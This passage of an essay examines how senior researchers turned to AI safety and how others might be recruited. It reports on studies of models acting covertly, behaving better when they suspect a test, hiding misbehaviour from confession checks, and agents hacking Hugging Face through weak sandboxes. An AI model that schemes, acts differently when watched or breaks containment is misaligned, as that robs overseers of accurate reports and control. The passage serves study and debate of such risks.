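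These numbers are only an illustration, and the paper doesn't measure either quantity for a real system. It argues that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which few predictors would do by accident. It argues that *C* is small because training never rewards harmful consequences. Both arguments are reasonable, but the safety case depends much more on them than on the inequality. The argument about *R* looks weaker, because neural networks often produce thousands of related answers from one simple internal pattern, so coordinated errors may be much more common than a count of separate mistakes would suggest.

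Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the paper doesn't cover honest mistakes from lack of data, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor. They specify what the text-rewriting software must do but don't supply a finished algorithm. They also concede that the network could hold beliefs it can't express in words, though they argue that it would still need many coordinated errors to do serious harm. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a wider design that also needs independent checks and operational controls.

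LawZero has raised money much faster than it has produced working systems. It had US$30 million at launch and more than US$35 million after a Gates Foundation grant that August, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. In September 2026, LawZero announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. In an October 2026 open letter to researchers at frontier labs, Bengio put the commitment at more than $200 million, apparently the same sum in US dollars. That is about 36 times CHAI's starting grant. The money will help pay for a Berlin office and dedicated computing in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

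LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for models such as Claude and Gemini, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Until then, nobody can tell whether Scientist AI predicts well enough to supervise the strongest agents. Reaching that level is hard because LawZero has ruled out the outcome-based reinforcement learning that companies use to make those agents capable.

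### Barak: methods inside a company

Barak's safety research has gone into practice fastest, but his own contribution is the hardest to identify because his main papers at OpenAI have several or many authors.

He was one of more than a dozen people at OpenAI who wrote *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., 2024). Companies had mostly trained models to refuse harmful requests by showing them examples, from which a model had to infer the rules. Deliberative alignment teaches the written rules directly. A model with the rules in its prompt writes answers and its reasoning about how the rules apply. A second model scores these, and the best become training examples. The prompts in those examples leave the rules out, so the model being trained has to learn to recall them. Reinforcement learning follows, again scored by a model that is given the rules. OpenAI used the method on o1, which was both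 harder to trick than the earlier GPT-4o and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checked whether the same method could reduce scheming, where a model secretly pursues goals of its own. They trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting important information. Across 26 evaluations covering more than 180 environments, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

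However, the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the models' reasoning to strengthen this awareness, and more common when they weakened it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models behaving well because they suspected a test, so the improvement could be smaller in real use. Barak was one of nearly 20 authors.

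He wrote the "confessions" paper of December 2025 with only six others. In this method, a model answers a request and then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. A judge rewards the report only for honesty, and the report doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the model isn't penalised for admitting that it cheated. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 this way. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases. Confessions don't prevent bad behaviour, though, and a model can't confess to a mistake it doesn't realise it has made.

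Barak's own contribution is much clearer in his essays and his Harvard course than in his co-authored papers, because author lists don't show who had which idea. He asked LessWrong readers for suggestions in July 2025 and posted what he had learned from the course that September, while it was still running. Other teachers could use those notes, although no one seems to have tracked whether his students went into AI safety.

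In his open letter, Bengio urges people who prioritise safety to leave frontier labs, because safety work there sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to release. This amounts to a criticism of Barak's choice of employer. But Bengio grants that staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. Barak's record supports this, since few outsiders could have trained o3 or GPT-5 to test these methods.

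### Hinton: public warning

Hinton's main output since 2023 has been speeches and interviews, which reached a larger audience after he won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. At a conference in August 2025, he suggested giving AI systems something like a mother's instincts, because a baby is a rare example of a weaker being that influences a stronger one. That October, he and Bengio signed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

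He also sits on the committee that nominates the speaker for the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto. The AI Safety Foundation, which he co-founded, hosts the series. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who developed RLHF at OpenAI, gave all three talks in November 2026. Hinton introduced the first evening and joined a conversation on the third, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*.

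Hinton's central argument is that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He compares the situation to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", except that the gap in intelligence could be much greater (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). The comparison explains the worry well but proves little, because it assumes that the adult has goals of its own and that the child has no help. Bengio is trying to build a machine without goals of its own, and Barak expects aligned AI systems to help people.

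There is no good measurement of how Hinton's warnings have affected public opinion or policy. One small piece of evidence is in *Driverless*, where Wells (2026), a journalist who had been reading about AI risk "distractedly", wrote that Hinton and Christiano had made it feel more real and urgent. Many people may have reacted similarly to Hinton's 2023 interviews. But models were improving quickly and other experts were speaking out over the same years, so a change in the polls wouldn't show how much was due to him.

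### What depended on who they were

Reputation probably mattered most for money and public attention. Conn reported that when Open Philanthropy funded CHAI, it called Russell an effective communicator with "a good reputation throughout the field". In February 2026, Canada and Germany named LawZero as a possible area of cooperation, and the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) described it as the work of a Turing Prize winner. An unknown researcher with the same safety case would have been very unlikely to raise this much before showing a product. The International AI Safety Report also needed a chair whom many governments would accept.

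It is harder to say how much the research needed senior skill. The off-switch example takes only basic probability, and the lead author was a doctoral student at the time. Russell helped identify a machine's certainty about its goal as the problem, and he built a place where students could work on it. But other people were close to the same ideas. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Fern and colleagues with introducing the same kind of game in 2014 under another name, and Soares and colleagues had formalised the shutdown problem by 2015. CHAI may have brought the idea to AI safety a few years sooner than others would have.

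Scientist AI is more likely to have needed someone like Bengio, because it draws on his years of work on reasoning and probability in neural networks. A newcomer would have struggled to design it. But this supports recruiting senior researchers only if the design works.

OpenAI would probably have produced most of Barak's joint research without him. It had the models, the other authors and a commercial reason to want AI that follows written rules. The Harvard course is a smaller contribution, but it probably depended on him more, because it needed a professor willing to teach it.

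A public warning from another famous scientist would probably make less difference now than Hinton's did when he left Google in 2023, because far fewer people of his standing were saying such things then. Bengio briefed the UN Security Council in autumn 2026, and he wrote that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, gave speeches very similar to his.

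## Whether four cases say anything about other senior researchers

People discuss Russell, Bengio, Hinton and Barak because they turned to safety. Professors who heard the same arguments and went back to their usual research get much less attention, so the four cases make such a change look more common than it is. This is a selection effect, the error of judging a whole group by members who were noticed because they were unusual.

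How much the four cases tell a recruiter depends on how many comparable researchers heard the arguments, which nobody has recorded. If 20 heard them, the four who turned to AI safety would be 20% of the group, and a recruiter could expect to persuade about one professor in five. The rate would fall to 0.2%, or one in 500, if 2,000 heard them.

Four is also an undercount, since these are only the most famous cases. If another 16 professors turned to AI safety without much publicity, the rate among 200 would be 10% instead of 2%. Even with the correct rate, recruiters couldn't estimate what they could achieve, because Russell, Bengio and Hinton turned without anyone recruiting them.

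### Yann LeCun

The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award are one comparison group of known size. Bengio and Hinton turned to AI safety, but Yann LeCun did not. He had seen the same chatbots and had at least as much standing to lose or use, but he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

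His main reasons are technical. According to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, he considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models", which are meant to learn how their surroundings behave and predict what will happen next. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software development. He expects gradual progress in many fields, so he doesn't think a superhuman system could suddenly appear and take over. He thinks developing AI is safer than building a jet, given proper standards. He also opposed calls to slow down, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

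That July, OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. LeCun told Forlini that such incidents were "totally preventable", because the agents had done what they were asked and the sandboxes meant to contain them were badly designed. He may well be right about the sandboxes, but an agent that does what it was asked by means nobody wanted is very close to the problem that worried Russell. Better containment solves that problem only if it improves as fast as the agents' ability to hack.

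His exception for software also matters because Bengio's current fear is of AI that speeds up its own development, and that work is largely software. LeCun's argument from gradual progress is stronger, since slow change gives people time to learn from failures, provided the early failures are survivable.

LeCun has a commercial interest in his view. He chairs AMI Labs, which builds world models for industry, according to *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026). Barak and Bengio may have similar interests, through Barak's employer and Bengio's fundraising, but none of these interests shows that anyone is wrong. LeCun's case shows that the evidence of 2022 and 2023 wasn't enough by itself to change an expert's mind. Bengio saw GPT-4 making progress on the reasoning abilities he had thought were missing, while LeCun still thinks the whole approach lacks something essential.

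Other sceptics accept more of the case for concern. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks AI already does harm and poses many risks, but rejects the idea that it will kill everyone by 2030 (Marcus 2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). Someone like him might agree to work on some safety problems without accepting the argument that persuaded Bengio.

### Opinion in the wider profession

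Surveys cover far more people than the list of Turing Award winners, but their results seem to conflict. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. When asked what one thing about AI worried them most, only 3% of respondents named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. Most respondents (87%) thought the benefits of AI matched or outweighed the risks.

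Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) had found much more concern in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median estimate was 5% on most versions of the question, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the survey's methods.

These results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the earlier survey came from an organisation focused on existential risk and pushed people to put numbers on something very uncertain. AI Impacts replies that its invitation didn't mention risk, and that the median was still 5% among people who had barely thought about the subject. Its survey also had a higher response rate, at 15%. O'Donovan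 and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started their survey. They analysed 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations, or about 4%.

The 5% figure is better evidence of what researchers think than of the actual risk, and many may have meant "unlikely but possible". Some people close to the field give much higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as putting the risk of extinction at about 50%. People who already think the risk is high are more likely to choose safety work, so we can't infer from their estimates what their former colleagues would conclude after a closer look.

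The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety ideas were also the least worried. Reading about safety may have raised the others' concern, which would encourage recruiters, but worried people also read more about safety. The 5% median among people who had hardly considered the question suggests that reading has a smaller effect, and LeCun has known the arguments for years without being persuaded.

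Opinion may have shifted since 2023, when Grace and colleagues found disagreement over whether faster or slower progress would be better. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the size of any shift is uncertain.

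But a researcher can give a 5% estimate or support a slowdown without turning to safety. Bengio accepted the argument in 2019 and kept his research programme for another four years. If many in his profession are now in that position, recruiters need to focus more on persuading them to change their work than on convincing them that a risk exists.

### An early test of persuasion

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates found 92 of them through papers submitted to two leading machine learning conferences. In the interviews, Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have a reason to avoid being shut off.

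Gates contacted 86 interviewees again five or six months later, and 82 replied. Fifty-one percent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work, which is a lot for a conversation of less than an hour. But *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that nobody in that 15% had shown interest in alignment research during the interview. Asking people whether they want to switch fields may therefore be a poor way to find those who will act.

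The numbers are limited because people were reporting to the person who had tried to persuade them, there was no comparison group, and a "new action" could be far smaller than a change of research direction. Gates also didn't ask everyone the same questions. Of the 55 people who discussed whether they would work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested, but Gates was less likely to raise the topic with those who had rejected the arguments.

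The interviews are also weak evidence about senior researchers, because so few took part. Gates spoke to 38 PhD students but only three full professors and two associate professors, and the median age was about 30. Age made little difference to how people received the arguments. This is some evidence against the claim that older people can't be persuaded, but almost nobody in the sample was old enough for a proper test. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were somewhat more sympathetic, but this result came from testing dozens of relationships without correcting for the number tested, so it might not recur in a new sample.

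Recruiters can learn more from what the interested researchers asked for, which was specific problems close to their existing work and skills. Few wanted to start again in a new field.

### People a recruiter did reach

Aaronson is the clearest example of a frontier lab deliberately recruiting a senior researcher. He planned to spend one year at OpenAI and stayed for two. His best-known work there was a method for watermarking text, which he described publicly in November 2022.

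A language model assigns each possible next word a probability *p* and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's method uses a secret function of the preceding words to give each candidate a number *r* between 0 and 1, then picks the word with the highest *r*^(1/*p*). Each word still comes up with probability *p*, so readers notice nothing. But the chosen words tend to have high values of *r*, which anyone who knows the function can check. When two words are equally likely, the chosen word's *r* averages 2/3, compared with 1/2 in ordinary text. Over 100 such choices, chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

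OpenAI built a prototype of Aaronson's text watermark but didn't release it while he was there, and paraphrasing the text with another model removes the watermark. The method is clever and draws on cryptography, which is close to Aaronson's own field. It helps detect cheating and propaganda, but it doesn't make a model pursue what people intend. His watermarking work therefore partly supports Yudkowsky's expectation that eminent recruits would not solve the central problem. Aaronson later started an alignment research group in Austin, so his time at OpenAI may matter more through the students he trains.

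Workshops and grants are cheaper than hiring a professor. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants, open to academic labs, for research on controlling superhuman AI. None of these programmes seems to have published how many professors were still working on safety a few years later. For fellowships, there is at least MATS's figure for its alumni, though it is flawed. Barak had both a workshop and a grant before his job. This fits the idea that workshops and grants help, but he had started arguing with safety researchers even earlier.

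Jacob Tsimerman looks much more like the person Colbourn wanted to hire. He is a number theorist at the University of Toronto who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, at 38, for helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture. At a press conference afterwards, he announced that he would join OpenAI to work on safety (Rieger, 2026, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*). One machine learning professor compared the move to hiring Lionel Messi as a project manager.

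Nobody had to persuade Tsimerman with a retreat and a reading list, because in 2025 he had already co-written a paper on "omnicidal" futures, in which AI kills most or all of humanity. His move shows that at least one top mathematician was willing to take a safety job. It doesn't show how other Fields medallists would respond if approached, and it is too early to judge his research at OpenAI.

He also moved at a time when mathematicians had other reasons to leave academia. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reported in April 2026 that some were leaving for OpenAI, Google and start-ups. AI was proving results that might once have made a mathematician's career, and many of those who left were not leaving to work on safety.

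### Persuading mathematicians to stay away

That wider movement worried a mathematician who posted *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* on LessWrong in the summer of 2026. The post describes people who had run leading research groups for decades joining OpenAI "without even having considered x-risk [existential risk] for five minutes". It also says that colleagues who had only stared incredulously at the mathematician's warnings a year earlier now stared and then asked what they should do.

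The author reports that private conversations persuaded about 20 mathematicians, all personal contacts, that the probability of catastrophe was above 5%. This is encouraging, but 5% was already the median among AI researchers in 2023, so the conversations may have moved these mathematicians only slightly past the typical view in a neighbouring field. The author doesn't report that any of them changed jobs. The method also relied on existing trust, and the author expected conversations with more distant acquaintances to take more effort, carry more risk and be less effective.

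The author thought it would be "much much easier" to talk academics out of joining frontier labs than to get them into alignment research. Many were considering the labs without having heard the basic case for existential risk, so one conversation might change their decision. Academics who decline a lab job can stay at a university, while those who take up alignment have to find a problem they can make progress on, and probably an employer and a supervisor too.

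The comments partly supported this. One mathematician moving into safety reported that Resolution, a research organisation, had closed its learning theory team to applications because too many people had applied. Others thought the mathematical problems in alignment were either too vague or too hard. When someone asked whether turning alignment into neat mathematical puzzles had ever attracted anyone to the field, nobody who replied named an example.

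Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, tried again by releasing a public collection of more than 100 pages of open problems, organised into eight research agendas. Claude and GPT generated the problems while he was writing a survey for mathematicians. The collection is close to what Gates's interviewees had asked for. It is unclear whether the problems are good enough, since an attractive problem could still be irrelevant to safety.

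Dissuasion has its own weakness, because, as commenters pointed out, people find it hard to accept a problem they can't help solve, and advice about what to do is easier to follow than advice about what to avoid. The benefit also depends on whom the lab hires instead. Keeping one mathematician at a university hardly slows a lab that can hire someone almost as good, but the effect could be much larger if only a few people have the necessary skill. That may be true here, since the author was describing some of the best mathematicians in the world.

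### Inside or outside the labs

Bengio goes further and wants people already working at the AI companies to leave. He addressed his October 2026 letter to researchers he had trained and to those who had learned from his work. He argues that safety efforts at the companies aren't slowing a dangerous race enough. He rejects the claim that the United States must build self-improving AI before China does, and each company's claim that only it would use the technology morally. He doesn't expect governments to regulate in time.

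The letter followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose post accusing the labs of gambling with people's lives drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Bengio quotes Coxon's account of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and tried only to make their own work as safe as possible. Bengio recognises the temptation because he once believed what he needed to believe to continue his research. He also uses the letter to recruit, telling readers that LawZero and organisations like it need more time and "people like you".

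According to Rieger, Tsimerman reached the opposite conclusion, that the best place for him to work on safety is within a machine learning lab. He doesn't seem to think the labs should move as fast as possible, since he welcomed an open letter from lab employees calling for the means to pause or slow AI development. Barak hasn't given a full public defence of working inside a lab, but he has said he values combining the industry and academic perspectives.

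The work gives each side some support. OpenAI trained o1 in written safety rules, which made it both safer and more attractive as a product, and this is the kind of help Bengio worries about. But work like the o3 tests needs a lab's access, and someone has to do it before a company releases such models. Aaronson's watermark shows that an insider can finish a safety tool and still have no power to release it.

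The effect of resigning also depends on who fills the job. If a less worried researcher replaces a worried one, the lab probably continues at the same speed with weaker safety work. Bengio's advice makes more sense if many people follow it at once, particularly people the labs can't easily replace. He is asking for a collective departure, but each reader has to decide without knowing who else will leave.

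Professors can try working inside an AI company more easily than most employees can. Barak kept his Harvard chair, and Aaronson went back to Austin. The Toronto Star described Tsimerman's move as a leave, although Rieger reports that he is leaving the university. Someone with a post to return to can resign over a decision they think is dangerous without giving up their career, but a non-disclosure agreement like Aaronson's may still prevent them from explaining why.
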